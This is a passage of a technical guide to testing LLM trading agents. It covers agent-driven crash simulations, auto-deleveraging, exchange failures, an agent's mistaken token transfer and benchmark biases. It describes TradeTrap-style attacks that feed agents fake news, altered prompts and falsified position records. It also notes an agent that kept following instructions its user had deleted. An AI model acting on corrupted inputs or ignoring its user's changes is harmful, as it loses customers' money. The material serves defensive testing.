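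Testers who want to measure forced selling directly have few sources. In *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), Garcia Seuma notes that Binance no longer provides its files of individual liquidations. Hyperliquid's records are public, but those he used begin in May 2025.

### Putting agents' decisions into a simulated market

Agents can deepen a crash even when nobody forces them to sell. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three language models react to falling prices, then simulated a stock market containing hundreds of agents that react the same way. The experiment is part of FARSIGHT, their framework for rating how trading agents cope with market stress and attacks.

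Each model received 108 market snapshots, three times each. In every snapshot, the model held 300 shares, was shown recent prices and its profit or loss, and chose to buy, sell or hold. Some snapshots also included an unsourced headline about an investigation into the company. Without a headline, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89 percent of cases where the price had dropped 6 percent in five minutes and its position was already losing money. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall if it had only just opened the position, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

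The simulated market runs for one hour in steps of one second. At each step,

price change = c × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

where c starts at 0.0004 dollars per share and can rise fivefold as the market becomes more volatile. The stock is always worth 100 dollars. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that, and sell when it is above. Each agent holds 300 shares, makes a decision every four minutes, and trades with the probabilities measured for its model. When an agent sells, it sells everything in one order.

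Wang and Saxena then introduced two external shocks. One is a moderate wave of selling, and the other is about the size of the US "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices fell about 9 percent and recovered within the hour. The table gives the average deepest fall.

| Market | Moderate selling | Crash like 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Gemini agents | 4.6% | 10.8% |
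| 400 DeepSeek agents | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, exchange pause | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, hard loss limits | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, automatic halt | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause copies a US rule for large stocks. The price cannot move more than 5 percent from its average over the previous five minutes, and if it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The pause helped in the larger crash but did not prevent the agents from making it worse. In runs where agents reacted to the headline, 400 agents pushed the price down by more than 9 percent on average. The pause never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because their orders were spread over four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

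The other two controls operate outside the language model. The automatic halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. The hard limits cap each position and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent. Together they removed the agents' effect on both price shocks and reduced the headline crash to 1.1 percent. The halt also activated needlessly in calm markets, 0.6 times per hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times per hour with 400 Gemini agents.

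#### How much depends on the assumptions

A rough calculation reproduces most of the DeepSeek result. In the larger crash, an outside seller sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. Value traders buy at that rate when the price is about 9 dollars too low, which matches the fall in the simulation without agents. If 400 agents sell all 120,000 of their shares within one four-minute cycle, they add 500 shares a second, and the price has to fall about 15 dollars before value traders buy at the combined rate. The simulation gives a fall of 17.3 dollars. If the agents decide every minute instead, the calculation gives a fall of 34 percent and the simulation gives 35.9 percent.

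The size of the crash depends heavily on how fast the agents sell and on how eagerly the value traders buy, which is an assumption. With half as many value traders, the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents is 31.6 percent, and with twice as many it is 8.6 percent, so the figure of 17.3 percent is not a reliable forecast. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because the DeepSeek agents deepened the crash by at least 3.5 percentage points in all 15 settings that Wang and Saxena tried.

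The size of the crash also depends on agents selling whole positions in one order. The models chose to sell nearly all their shares when they sold, but they had been asked for a single order. The crash reaches 13.2 percent if each agent splits its sale into two orders and 11.2 percent if it uses four. It reaches 13.3 percent when agents trade on different cycles, from one to ten minutes long, and 12.8 percent with a mixture of the three models. All of these are smaller than 17.3 percent but larger than the 9.2 percent without agents.

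The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on how deep the market is. In the simulation, selling 12 million dollars of stock over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 percent, which Wang and Saxena compare to the effect in a thinly traded stock. In the main runs, crashing a market ten times deeper took about ten times as many agents.

#### What changes with leverage

FARSIGHT's agents own their shares outright, so no broker can force them to sell. An agent that stops trading keeps its shares. Freezing a leveraged agent's orders does not stop the exchange from liquidating its positions.

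The closest thing to forced liquidation in the experiment was a stop-loss that automatically sold each position after a 3 percent loss. With this rule, the stock lost over half its value in 400 of 450 runs, as each round of selling triggered more agents' stop-losses. The automatic halt did not cover these sales, and the larger crash still became a collapse in all 150 runs with the halt switched on.

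The price formula partly explains the size of that collapse. Selling 120,000 shares in one second would lower the price by 48 dollars even before volatility thinned the market. Still, a tester should not assume that FARSIGHT's controls would protect a fleet of leveraged agents. Limiting leverage before a crash is probably safer than freezing the agents during one.

### When the exchange closes a winning position

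*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up 1,000 dollars for a 10,000-dollar long position, which the exchange begins to liquidate after a 9 percent fall. If the exchange sells when the price is down 9.5 percent, the trader has lost 950 dollars and 50 remain. Some exchanges put this remainder into an insurance fund. If the price drops so suddenly that the exchange can sell only at a 12 percent loss, the trader has lost 1,200 dollars and the fund has to cover the missing 200. When the fund cannot cover the shortfalls, the exchange closes winning positions on the other side, a process called auto-deleveraging.

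Most exchanges decide which winners to close by multiplying profit by leverage. Marziano recovered Hyperliquid's version of the score from its software:

score = (notional / account value) × (profit / notional at entry)

A trader with leverage of ten and a 10 percent profit scores 1.0, while one with leverage of two and a 20 percent profit scores 0.4, so the exchange closes the first trader's position first. Marziano also found that some markets on Hyperliquid's test network skip the usual shortfall threshold and go straight to auto-deleveraging, so a simulator may need a different rule for each asset.

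Accounts low on the list can still have their positions closed. On 10 October 2025, Hyperliquid closed 2.1 billion dollars of positions this way in 12 minutes, according to Chitra. Campbell, Hey and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* that Hyperliquid tended to close affected accounts completely, with little regard to their leverage.

#### A hedge that disappears

Auto-deleveraging is especially dangerous for an agent that hedges with a short position. Suppose an agent buys 50 coins at 125 dollars each and opens an equal short position in a perpetual future. The price then falls to 100 dollars. The coins have lost 1,250 dollars and the short has gained 1,250, so the agent is no worse off before costs. It now holds 5,000 dollars of coins and an equal short.

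The exchange then closes the short at 100 dollars. The agent keeps its gain, so its equity doesn't change. But if the price falls another 20 percent, the coins lose 1,000 dollars and nothing offsets the loss. A sandbox without auto-deleveraging still credits the short with a 1,000-dollar gain and shows the agent as hedged. The exchange doesn't count coins the agent keeps elsewhere when it calculates its score, so it scores the hedge like any other profitable bet.

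Professional traders face this problem too. cryptonewz (2026) reports that on 10 October exchanges closed profitable positions belonging to market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. Market makers typically hold coins against equal short positions.

The effect can also be favorable. If the price rises 20 percent after the exchange closes the short, the agent makes 1,000 dollars it would not otherwise have made. Campbell and colleagues discuss an analysis of Hyperliquid's records that found many closed shorts turned out well because the exchange had closed them near the bottom. Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took 45 to 52 million dollars more in profits from winning traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. The two analyses measure different things, and neither removes the problem that a hedged agent ends up with a bet it did not choose.

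A tester can check this without simulating an exchange full of traders. During a replayed crash, the sandbox closes all or half of the agent's short between two of the agent's turns. In one run, prices then fall another 20 percent, and in another they recover. The tester records how long the agent takes to notice, whether it sells the coins or opens a new short, and whether it keeps reporting that it is hedged.

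### Building a market that responds

*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a useful starting point for a tester who needs prices to react. It simulates an order book with a market maker, several kinds of trader and one leveraged account. The tester can add the causes of a crash in stages: lasting price impact from the initial sale, then a market maker that withdraws, then forced liquidation along with other traders who react to prices.

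The withdrawal rule sets the number of units offered at each price:

Q = Q₀ × max(0.25, 1 − βs / κ)

Q₀ is the normal amount, s measures how far and how fast the price has fallen, and β and κ control how strongly the market maker reacts. If βs is half of κ, the amount on offer halves. A drop like this could move the four-account example from its milder version to its worse one mid-crash. Under the liquidation rule, the leveraged account sells a set fraction of its position at each step while its equity is below maintenance margin.

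*CrashGym* needs changes before it can test a trading agent. Its language model acts as a policymaker that chooses between making the leveraged trader halve its position and posting a standing offer to buy. The tester would have to give the agent its own account and replace the single leveraged trader with many, each with a different liquidation price. Lu and colleagues also have not calibrated the market to real data.

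More detail does not always improve a simulator. Lu and colleagues compared two versions of a simulator, one of which also let a trader's mix of strategies evolve. Choosing the policy that did better in the simpler version was right in 47 of 48 cases, compared with 46 for the version with evolving strategies. A tester can run a similar check by adding one mechanism at a time and seeing whether the verdict on the agent changes.

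*Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) gives a much cheaper approximation, which multiplies the normal slippage on a sale by

1 + γ × average leverage

where γ sets the strength of the cascade effect. If γ is 0.1 and average leverage is five, a sale that would normally lose 2 percent to slippage loses 3 percent. This can make forced sales in a replay more realistic, but the tester has to choose γ, and the average leverage does not show whether many accounts share nearly the same liquidation price.

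### When a single-agent test can ignore price impact

The table shows roughly how much a forced sale of bitcoin would have moved the price on Hyperliquid. It gives the size of the sale multiplied by Garcia Seuma's estimate of the price impact per dollar sold, assuming that a sale twice as large has twice the effect.

| Forced sale | Day before the crash | 21:20–22:10 on 10 October | 22:10–24:00 on 10 October |
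| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50,000 | 0.0005% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| $5 million | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| $50 million | 0.5% | 1.0% | 12% |

The forced sale of the example account, shown in the first row, hardly moves the price even late in the crash, so a test of one such agent trading bitcoin can replay recorded prices and ignore the agent's effect on them. The same is true for a fleet the size of DXAP's, since a hundred agents with 5,000-dollar positions would sell only 500,000 dollars in total. The test still needs to apply realistic slippage to the agents' own sales, because the columns show averages and trading can cost far more in the worst minutes.

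The third row could represent 10,000 copies of an agent, each with a 5,000-dollar position. If they use similar leverage and buy at about the same time, the exchange may liquidate them together. The 12 percent figure extends the estimate well beyond the sales that Garcia Seuma observed in that period, but it is too large for a tester to dismiss. A developer planning to sell the same agent to thousands of customers needs to test the copies together, even if each customer has a small account.

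A market that is usually busy can also become thin for a few minutes. Allium's *A 24/7 Equity Perp on Hyperliquid Liquidated $59M in Minutes* describes a perpetual future on shares of SK Hynix, a Korean chipmaker. Trading in the contract reached 1.74 billion dollars on its busiest day. An agent that trades at night or in smaller coins needs a price impact estimate based on those conditions.

Share markets can have the same problem when one investor holds very large positions. Archegos, a private US investment firm, used contracts with several banks to take leveraged positions in a small number of stocks. When some of those stocks fell in March 2021, it could not meet its margin calls, and the banks sold large blocks of the shares they held against the contracts. Prices fell further and several banks lost heavily, with Credit Suisse losing the most. A replay that treated Archegos as too small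 to affect prices would have left out one of the main causes of the losses.

A single-agent test can usually ignore price impact when the agent's position, multiplied by the number of copies of the agent likely to sell with it, is small compared with what the market can absorb on a bad day. The test still needs to cover auto-deleveraging, because an exchange can close even a tiny short position, which would leave a hedged agent exposed however deep the market is.

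## Modelling defaults and mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent can lose its money even when no price moves against it. An exchange may stop paying withdrawals, or the agent may send a payment to the wrong address. Price data contains neither event, so the tester has to add both to the sandbox, even for a cash-only agent.

### When a venue stops paying

FTX, then one of the largest crypto exchanges, stopped withdrawals on 8 November 2022 and filed for bankruptcy three days later. The first repayments came 27 months later, in February 2025. Customers with claims of up to $50,000 received about 119 percent of what FTX owed them, including interest. Customers with larger claims waited longer.

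The 119 percent figure is misleading for anyone who held crypto, because the court valued claims at prices on the day of the filing, when a bitcoin was worth about 16,900 dollars. A customer who held one bitcoin received about 20,000 dollars when bitcoin cost about 96,000, so the payment could buy back only about a fifth of a coin. A sandbox should therefore fix the agent's claim at the prices on the day of the failure while market prices continue to change.

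Binance's customers fared much better after hackers stole about $6.3 billion of crypto on 29 October 2026. They lost access to their deposits for a while but apparently did not lose the deposits themselves. Binance (2026) promised to absorb the loss, and The Straits Times' *Binance resumes bitcoin, ether withdrawals after covering bulk of stolen US$6.3 billion* (2026) reports that it had replaced 95 percent of the stolen tokens by 1 November. Bitcoin withdrawals resumed that day, less than three days after the theft. Faisal's *Binance Fully Lifts Withdrawal Suspension Four Weeks After Record $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) reports that the last restrictions ended on 26 November.

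A delay can be expensive even when the exchange eventually pays everyone. Suppose an agent keeps 8,000 dollars at one exchange and 2,000 at another, where the 2,000 is collateral for a 10,000-dollar position with a maintenance margin of 10 percent. The agent plans to send more collateral if the price falls, but the first exchange freezes withdrawals. The price then falls 12 percent, and the second exchange liquidates the position at a loss of about 1,100 dollars. Another 1,000 dollars of collateral would have kept the position open until the price had fallen 22 percent. Binance promised to cover the stolen funds, but that would not compensate for a loss like this one. A freeze combined with a price drop is realistic, since crypto prices fell the day after the theft.

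*Binance resumes withdrawals after crypto heist* (Malinga, 2026) reports that deposits at Binance stayed open throughout the suspension of withdrawals. An agent that moves spare cash on a schedule could have kept sending money to the exchange while unable to withdraw it. A tester can simulate this by disabling withdrawals, leaving deposits on, and checking whether the agent stops depositing.

The theft also left Binance with less protection against later losses. *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* (Brooks, 2026) puts the exchange's emergency fund at about 500 million dollars in early December, half its usual size. Some of the replacement money came from the fund that covers futures traders' unpaid losses, and shrinking that fund makes auto-deleveraging more likely in a crash. A simulator that keeps the chance of failure constant leaves out this added risk.

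If a US broker fails, SIPC protects each customer for up to 500,000 dollars, including at most 250,000 in cash, according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026). For an agent with 10,000 dollars of listed shares at a member broker, a tester can reasonably assume full recovery and model only the delay.

### Setting the chance, the recovery and the delay

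A simple model of default needs the yearly chance that the venue fails (p), the share of the money that customers recover (r), and the time they wait. If the agent keeps a share w of its funds at the venue, then

expected loss per year = w × p × (1 − r)

loss if the venue fails = w × (1 − r)

If an agent keeps 80 percent of its funds at a venue with a 2 percent annual chance of failure, and would recover half of them, its expected loss is 0.8 percent a year. In most years it loses nothing, but in the year of a failure it loses 40 percent. A sandbox that subtracted 0.8 percent from annual returns would get the average right but leave out the loss that could end the account.

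The wait adds to the loss. If the recovered half arrives after two years, and the agent could have earned 4 percent a year elsewhere, the loss, valued at the time of the failure, is about 43 percent of the account. Splitting the same money between two such venues leaves the expected loss unchanged. It halves the loss from a single failure, to 20 percent of the account, but roughly doubles the chance of having one. Splitting the money helps only if the two venues don't fail together.

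A sandbox in which venues never default rewards the agent for choosing whichever one pays the most interest. Suppose a safe venue pays 4 percent and another pays 4.5 percent but has a 2 percent chance of failing, in which case the agent loses the interest and half its deposit. The second venue's expected return is about 3.4 percent, yet it earns more than the safe venue in every test where it doesn't fail. It would need to pay 5.1 percent to match the safe venue on average. The required rate is 4.3 percent if the chance of failure is 0.5 percent, and 6.8 percent if the chance is 5 percent. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely for a particular exchange, so it is worth running the test with all three to see whether the verdict on the agent changes.

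Waiting for a random failure won't work in a short test. At 2 percent a year, a venue gets through three months without failing about 99.5 percent of the time. The tester should instead force a failure in some runs and use the probability only when estimating average returns. The cases above suggest three scenarios:

| Scenario | Time without access | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze, like Binance in 2026 | 3 days for some assets, 4 weeks for others | All |
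| Bankruptcy, like FTX for small claims | 27 months | 119% in dollars, about 21% in bitcoin |
| Failure of a US broker | Several values, since the tester has to assume one | All, within SIPC's limits |

A fourth run covers a worse bankruptcy, in which half is recovered. Each failure should also freeze or close any positions at the venue, so that a short position there no longer protects coins held elsewhere.

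FTX stopped withdrawals after customers had rushed for several days to take their money out. The sandbox can copy this by making withdrawals take minutes, then hours, before they stop. The venue should recover in some runs, or the test will favor an agent that withdraws at every rumor. Binance survived such a rush. According to CBS News' *Binance customers withdraw more than $4.6 billion after crypto heist*, customers withdrew more than 4.6 billion dollars after it reopened, and the outflow net of new deposits was 2.1 percent of its holdings.

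### The 250,000-dollar transfer

The best-known mistaken payment by an AI agent happened on 22 February 2026. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given an agent named Lobstar Wilde a crypto wallet with 50,000 dollars and its own account on X. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and sent it 5 percent of the supply. When a user on X asked for money to treat his uncle's tetanus, the agent meant to send him a small amount of this token but sent its entire holding.

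The figure of 250,000 dollars comes from the agent's own post that day, which ForkLog reproduces: "a quarter million dollars to a man whose uncle has tetanus". SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* values the same tokens at about 441,000 dollars. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for roughly 40,000 dollars. The transfer is on a public blockchain, so only its value is in doubt. The sale price is probably closest to what the agent could have raised by selling quickly. A sandbox that values a thinly traded token at its last price would have overstated both the loss and the agent's wealth before it.

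The cause matters more for test design. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, blames a misread request for a donation. Finder also describes a misread instruction. Pash's own account is different. He posted a retrospective the next day, as HODL FM shows, and SolanaFloor summarizes it:

1. The agent's session crashed because the name of a tool was too long. The crash stopped the software from saving the agent's recent memory.
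2. Pash started a new session. The agent still had its personality files and long-term notes, but it no longer knew that it owned about 52 million tokens.
3. It bought a small number of tokens to give away, checked its balance, and saw 52 million.
4. It assumed that this was what it had just bought, and sent it all.

Pash built the agent and knows its logs, so his version is more credible. By his account, the agent understood the request and checked its balance before paying. The check failed because the agent didn't compare the balance with anything. If it had read the balance before and after the purchase, or refused to send more than a few hundred dollars at once, it would have kept the tokens. A tester can reproduce the fault by giving an agent a large holding, restarting it without its recent memory, and asking it to buy and send a small amount of the same asset.

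### Repeated orders and missing stops

Automated traders made irreversible mistakes long before language models. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight Capital, a large trading firm, describes how Knight installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers shortly before 1 August 2012. On that morning, incoming orders accidentally switched on an old function that was still on the eighth server. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that tracked how much of the order had been filled, so the server kept sending them.

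In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's trading system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with billions of dollars of unwanted stock and lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly.

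A backtest of Knight's trading strategy would have missed this, because the fault lay in the software between the strategy and the market. A language model agent can make a smaller version of the same mistake if it sends an order, gets no reply, and sends it again. Knight's failed repair is also a reason to test what happens when somebody intervenes, by triggering the emergency stop while orders are still going out and checking that it stops them.

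A missing order can be as dangerous as a duplicate one. During one 48-hour period on DXAP, 24 of 35 new positions lacked their stops. The software opened each position first and added the stop afterwards. When it hit its quota, it returned an error and did not allow the agent to retry, so the position stayed open without a stop. For a 5,000-dollar position, a stop 2 percent away limits the loss to about 100 dollars if it fills at its price. Without the stop, the position can lose 556 dollars before liquidation, assuming the 10 percent maintenance margin used earlier.

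Barton and colleagues recommend a single command that either opens the position and places the stop together or does neither, and they consider this the most valuable change they could make to the platform. It seems much more reliable than asking the agent to check afterwards, because DXAP's agents wake up no more than once every 15 minutes and a position can go unprotected for at least that long.

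### What existing tests cover

*When Hallucination Costs Millions* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents CAIA, a benchmark about crypto markets, where mistakes are usually permanent and many people are trying to deceive the agent. Its 178 tasks, such as tracing funds through a blockchain or judging whether a project is secure, have known answers. With tools, GPT-5 did best of the 17 models tested, answering 67.4 percent correctly, compared with 80 percent for 16 junior analysts who did a tenth of the tasks. Newer models would probably do better.

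CAIA tests the research that should come before an irreversible transaction, but not the transaction itself. Its tools search the web, read blockchain and market data, and run calculations, so a right answer does not show that an agent would send the right amount to the right address. The models used web search for 55.5 percent of their tool calls, even when a specialized tool could read the answer directly from the blockchain. An agent that looks up a payment address through web search could find one planted by a thief.

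Dai and colleagues also warn against the common practice of scoring an AI model as having solved a task if any one of several attempts succeeds. For irreversible actions, only the first attempt should count. Suppose an agent gets a payment right 60 percent of the time. With five independent attempts, it has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But if it makes five real payments, the chance that all five are right is only 8 percent.

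*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the Lobstar Wilde failure. It ran stock-trading agents, each with 5,000 dollars, through a one-month backtest and tampered with one part of the system at a time. Two of the faults give the agent false information about what it owns. In one, the testers add invented trades to the file where the agent stores its positions, so the agent appears to have sold some stocks and bought others. In the other, they falsify the positions, completed orders, cash balance or profit that the agent sees after it acts.

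Yan and colleagues also tested fake news and altered prompts. Across all the faults, they found that a small error in one part could spread through later decisions. Agents put too much money into one stock, let their positions grow out of control, or had large drawdowns. This happened both to agents that choose their own tools and to those that follow a fixed sequence of steps. The experiments show what a corrupted record can do, but not how often records go wrong by accident, because the testers caused the faults deliberately.

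Records also go wrong without an attacker. One DXAP agent opened 31 of 32 positions under strategy instructions that its user had deleted, and was still citing them three weeks later. *TradeTrap* usefully calculates results from the true trading record, whatever the agent believes. Any sandbox that injects such faults needs to keep the true record separate from the one the agent sees.

### Why resets hide careless agents

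Many benchmarks give the agent a fresh balance for every task or episode. PredictionMarketBench, for example, starts each episode with 1,000 dollars. This makes episodes easy to compare, but it also means that losses from a mistake in one episode don't carry over to the next.

Suppose a careful agent checks each payment and earns 0.9 percent per episode. A careless one skips the checks and earns 2 percent, but has a 1 percent chance per episode of sending its whole balance to the wrong address. If every episode starts with full funds, the careless agent averages 0.98 percent and ranks first. If each agent instead keeps one account for 100 episodes, the careful agent turns 10,000 dollars into about 24,500, and the careless one has a 63 percent chance of losing everything.

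In most reset episodes, the only difference between the two agents is that the careless one earns more. A tester can't tell from the final balances which agent checks before paying, and would have to read the logs to find out. Short episodes also end before the agent can discover some errors, such as a duplicate order that would appear on the next day's statement.

A sandbox reset usually restores the agent's memory and money together, but a real crash can erase the memory and leave the money unchanged. That mismatch caused the Lobstar Wilde transfer, and a benchmark that resets both will never produce it. Resetting everything between independent runs is fine, but within a run the balance, open orders and effects of past mistakes should persist. In a few runs, the agent should restart partway through with only its saved files.

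### Rules for a sandbox with permanent mistakes

The sandbox should not refund losses caused by an agent's errors. Finder reviewed five retail platforms that offer trading agents and found that all of them make the customer bear the risk of the agent's decisions. Crypto transfers are occasionally recoverable, and Binance reported that about 2.85 billion dollars of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted. But Binance had help from other companies and law enforcement, which a customer who mistypes an address is unlikely to get. If the tester models recovery, the agent should get back only part of the lost funds, and only after a delay.

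Confirmations should also arrive late in some runs. During the Binance theft, one transfer of about 2,960 ether stayed pending for a while before it went through. An agent that treats "pending" as "failed" might send the money again. To test this, the tester can accept a 2,000-dollar transfer, withhold the reply for ten minutes, and see whether the agent sends another 2,000. If the real venue lets customers attach a unique identifier to each order to prevent duplicates, the sandbox should too. The tester should then check that the agent reuses the identifier when it retries.

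The tester can inject the other faults one at a time, keeping everything else the same:

| Fault | How to create it | What a safe agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recipient | Change a few characters in a saved address | Compares it with a trusted record and stops |
| Wrong size | Add a zero to the requested amount | Asks the user before exceeding its usual limit |
| Forgotten holding | Restart the agent without its recent memory | Reads its balance before and after each purchase |
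| Missing stop | Accept the purchase but reject the stop | Places another stop or closes the position |
| False record | Add a trade that never happened to the agent's notes | Trusts the venue's record over its own |
| Failed shutdown | Pause the agent while an order is pending | Its software cancels the order or reports that it can't |

Most payments in the test should be normal, for example 180 out of 200, so that the agent doesn't learn to expect a trap. The tester counts both the bad payments that went through and the normal ones that the agent refused, because an agent that blocks everything would get a perfect score on the first count.

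In the shutdown test, the tester should stop the agent and then try to spend from its wallet using each permission it has granted. Binance suspended withdrawals during the theft, but the attackers had already obtained the right to move funds from one of Binance's wallets without using its withdrawal system. The last unauthorized transfer went through almost four hours after the first. An agent with a crypto wallet may grant similar rights to trading software, so money could still leave the wallet after the agent stops.

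## Avoiding backtest errors that hide large losses

A sandbox can compute margin correctly and include failed exchanges, yet still pass a dangerous agent if the market history it replays leaves out the events that would have caused large losses. Backtest errors are best known for inflating profit, and a reader who thinks a reported return is double the true figure can halve it. But if an error removes the only liquidation from a test, the reader can't adjust for it, because the results show no liquidation at all.

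*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies for six threats to backtests: using information before it was available, the model's memory of the test period, the choice of assets, trading costs, the choice of configuration, and testing in too few kinds of market. No study fully documented how it dealt with any of the first five. For the sixth, the review's text says that four studies reported results for at least two distinct market periods, but its table shows six. The review assesses only what the papers report, so it doesn't show that any particular result is wrong.

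### Agents that remember the crash

The training data of a language model trained in 2026 includes accounts of the market crash of early 2020. If an agent built on that model is tested on data from those weeks and sells in time, the tester can't tell whether it inferred the crash from the market data or recalled it from training. Either way, the agent avoids the margin call, so the tester doesn't learn how it would handle one.

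Models may remember crashes better than other events. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) found in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* that a model's recall of company outcomes peaked in years with unusually heavy media coverage. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which a model read earnings calls from 2019 and named COVID-19 as a risk.

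*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) provides the closest evidence that this memory changes behavior. Models received a monthly snapshot of US economic data and proposed trading ideas, each with a direction. Jia compared 11 crisis months from 2008 to 2022 with 36 calm ones. Adding only the date to the snapshot made all six 2026-generation models more pessimistic about the crisis months relative to the calm ones. When Jia put false dates on the data, the pessimism followed the false dates. But the models only proposed ideas and had no account that could lose money.

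*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published agent designs, all using GPT-4o, in one period before the model's training cutoff and one after it. The market rose by 13 to 14 percent in both periods. After the cutoff, the agents' total returns were 50 to 72 percent lower and their Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 percent lower. The model's memory of the earlier period is a plausible cause, but the periods also differed in other ways. The comparison did not cover drawdowns.

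*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that models always use what they remember. The study covers 91 runs by six models in the US stock market during the crash and rebound of 2020, the long decline of 2022 and the rally of 2026. Without any data, GPT-5.6 Luna recalled quite well how individual stocks had moved in 2022, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between its answers and the actual moves. Yet its forecasts were no better when it could see the companies' real names.

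The agents also failed to avoid the 2020 crash, even though every model's training data extended past it. With names and dates hidden, they held 69 percent of their equity in stocks at the market's peak, 14 percent at the low and 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the rebound. They generally held more stock when shown real names and dates.

Nobody has shown that memory of a past crash saved an agent from liquidation, but a tester can't rule it out. It is safest to count a failure in a famous crash as evidence against the agent and to give a pass little weight.

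#### Finding a crash the model has not seen

Models do not reliably report what they already know about a backtest period. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about past prices, economic figures and interest rate decisions. GPT-5 answered 76 percent correctly, compared with about 27 percent expected from guessing, but claimed to know only 38 percent of the answers. Telling it to answer as if on a past date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39 to 1 percent but barely changed its accuracy. An agent told to "assume today is 19 February 2020" may therefore stop mentioning what it knows about later events without losing that knowledge.

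Testing on data from after the model's training cutoff is better. Developers' published cutoffs are usually late enough. Of the seven models with an official cutoff that Jia could check, five stopped recalling market outcomes three to eight months before that date, one at the date, and one a month after it. Starting the test period a few months after the official cutoff leaves some margin for error. The agent should also have no web search, because it could use it to look up the crash.

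This approach leaves a short test period, which may contain no crash. Testers can currently use bitcoin's fall in early December 2026, because no model released before then can have learned of it in training. It's only one crash, and it will stop being usable as developers train new models.

For older crashes, the tester can hide names and dates, rescale prices to start at 100, and run the agent several times. The tester can then run more tests on the same prices, showing the real date in some and a date from a calm year in others. If the agent holds much less leverage under the real date, it is probably reacting to the date.

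### News that arrives too early

Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date. A headline published at 16:05 then appears next to that day's 16:00 closing price, and the agent can trade at a price set before the news existed.

Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys after good earnings news and sells short after bad. The rule earned 0.32 percent per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date and traded from close to close. It lost 0.07 percent per trade when Wang released each headline at its publication time and traded at the next opening price.

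For a leveraged account, the error can hide ruin. Suppose an agent holds 50,000 dollars of one stock on 10,000 dollars of equity, and the stock closes at 100 dollars a share. Five minutes later the company announces a fraud investigation, and the stock opens at 75 the next morning. The faulty backtest lets the agent sell at 100 and lose nothing, but in reality it would lose 12,500 dollars and owe its broker 2,500.

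Seeing news early can also make an agent look riskier. In another of Wang's experiments, agents saw the evening's headlines before deciding but still traded at the next opening price. Their maximum drawdowns were 2 percentage points larger than those of agents that saw the news on time. Because fixing a leak may improve or worsen the results, a tester has to find the leak and rerun the test.

Wang's benchmark includes a check for future information leaking into the agent's prompts. It keeps the agent's recorded replies, replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, and rebuilds the prompts. If any prompt up to that day changes, it contains leaked information.

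The check has to fall on a day when the agent trades. Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of 12 runs by agents that traded every fifth day. When the check ran at fixed points in each period, it missed three of the four kinds in every 2026 run. It caught all 48 leaks when it was moved to trading days.

### Assets and exchanges that disappeared

A tester who downloads prices for today's largest companies gets only companies that survived. The 56 large companies in Wang's test would have returned 40.1 percent in 2020 if held in equal amounts, compared with 17.2 percent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Wang discloses this bias. For a safety test, the missing bankruptcies matter more than the inflated returns that critics usually point to.

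Suppose the account with 10,000 dollars of equity splits its 50,000 dollars equally among ten stocks, and one goes to zero. The account loses half its equity, whereas a cash account with the same ten stocks would lose 10 percent. It now has 5,000 dollars of equity and 45,000 dollars of stock, so with a maintenance margin of 10 percent, a further fall of about 1.2 percent triggers liquidation. If each company has an independent 1 percent chance of failing during the year, almost one account in ten will hold a stock that fails, but a backtest on data that includes only surviving companies will show none of these losses.

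Xu and colleagues found no study that reconstructed which assets were available at the time or how the agent's positions ended when an asset disappeared. The selection can also be hard to spot. FinCon, one of the systems they reviewed, included only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods. A company that collapsed early in the test would have had less time to reach that number.

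When failed assets are added back to a backtest, the simulator also needs data on what their holders received. If a stock last trades at 20 dollars and its shareholders eventually get nothing, a simulator that keeps the last price will value a worthless position at 20 dollars a share indefinitely. Crypto price histories that come only from exchanges still in business have a similar gap, because they leave out the final days of failed exchanges, when prices there may have differed widely from prices elsewhere.

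### Prices recorded too far apart

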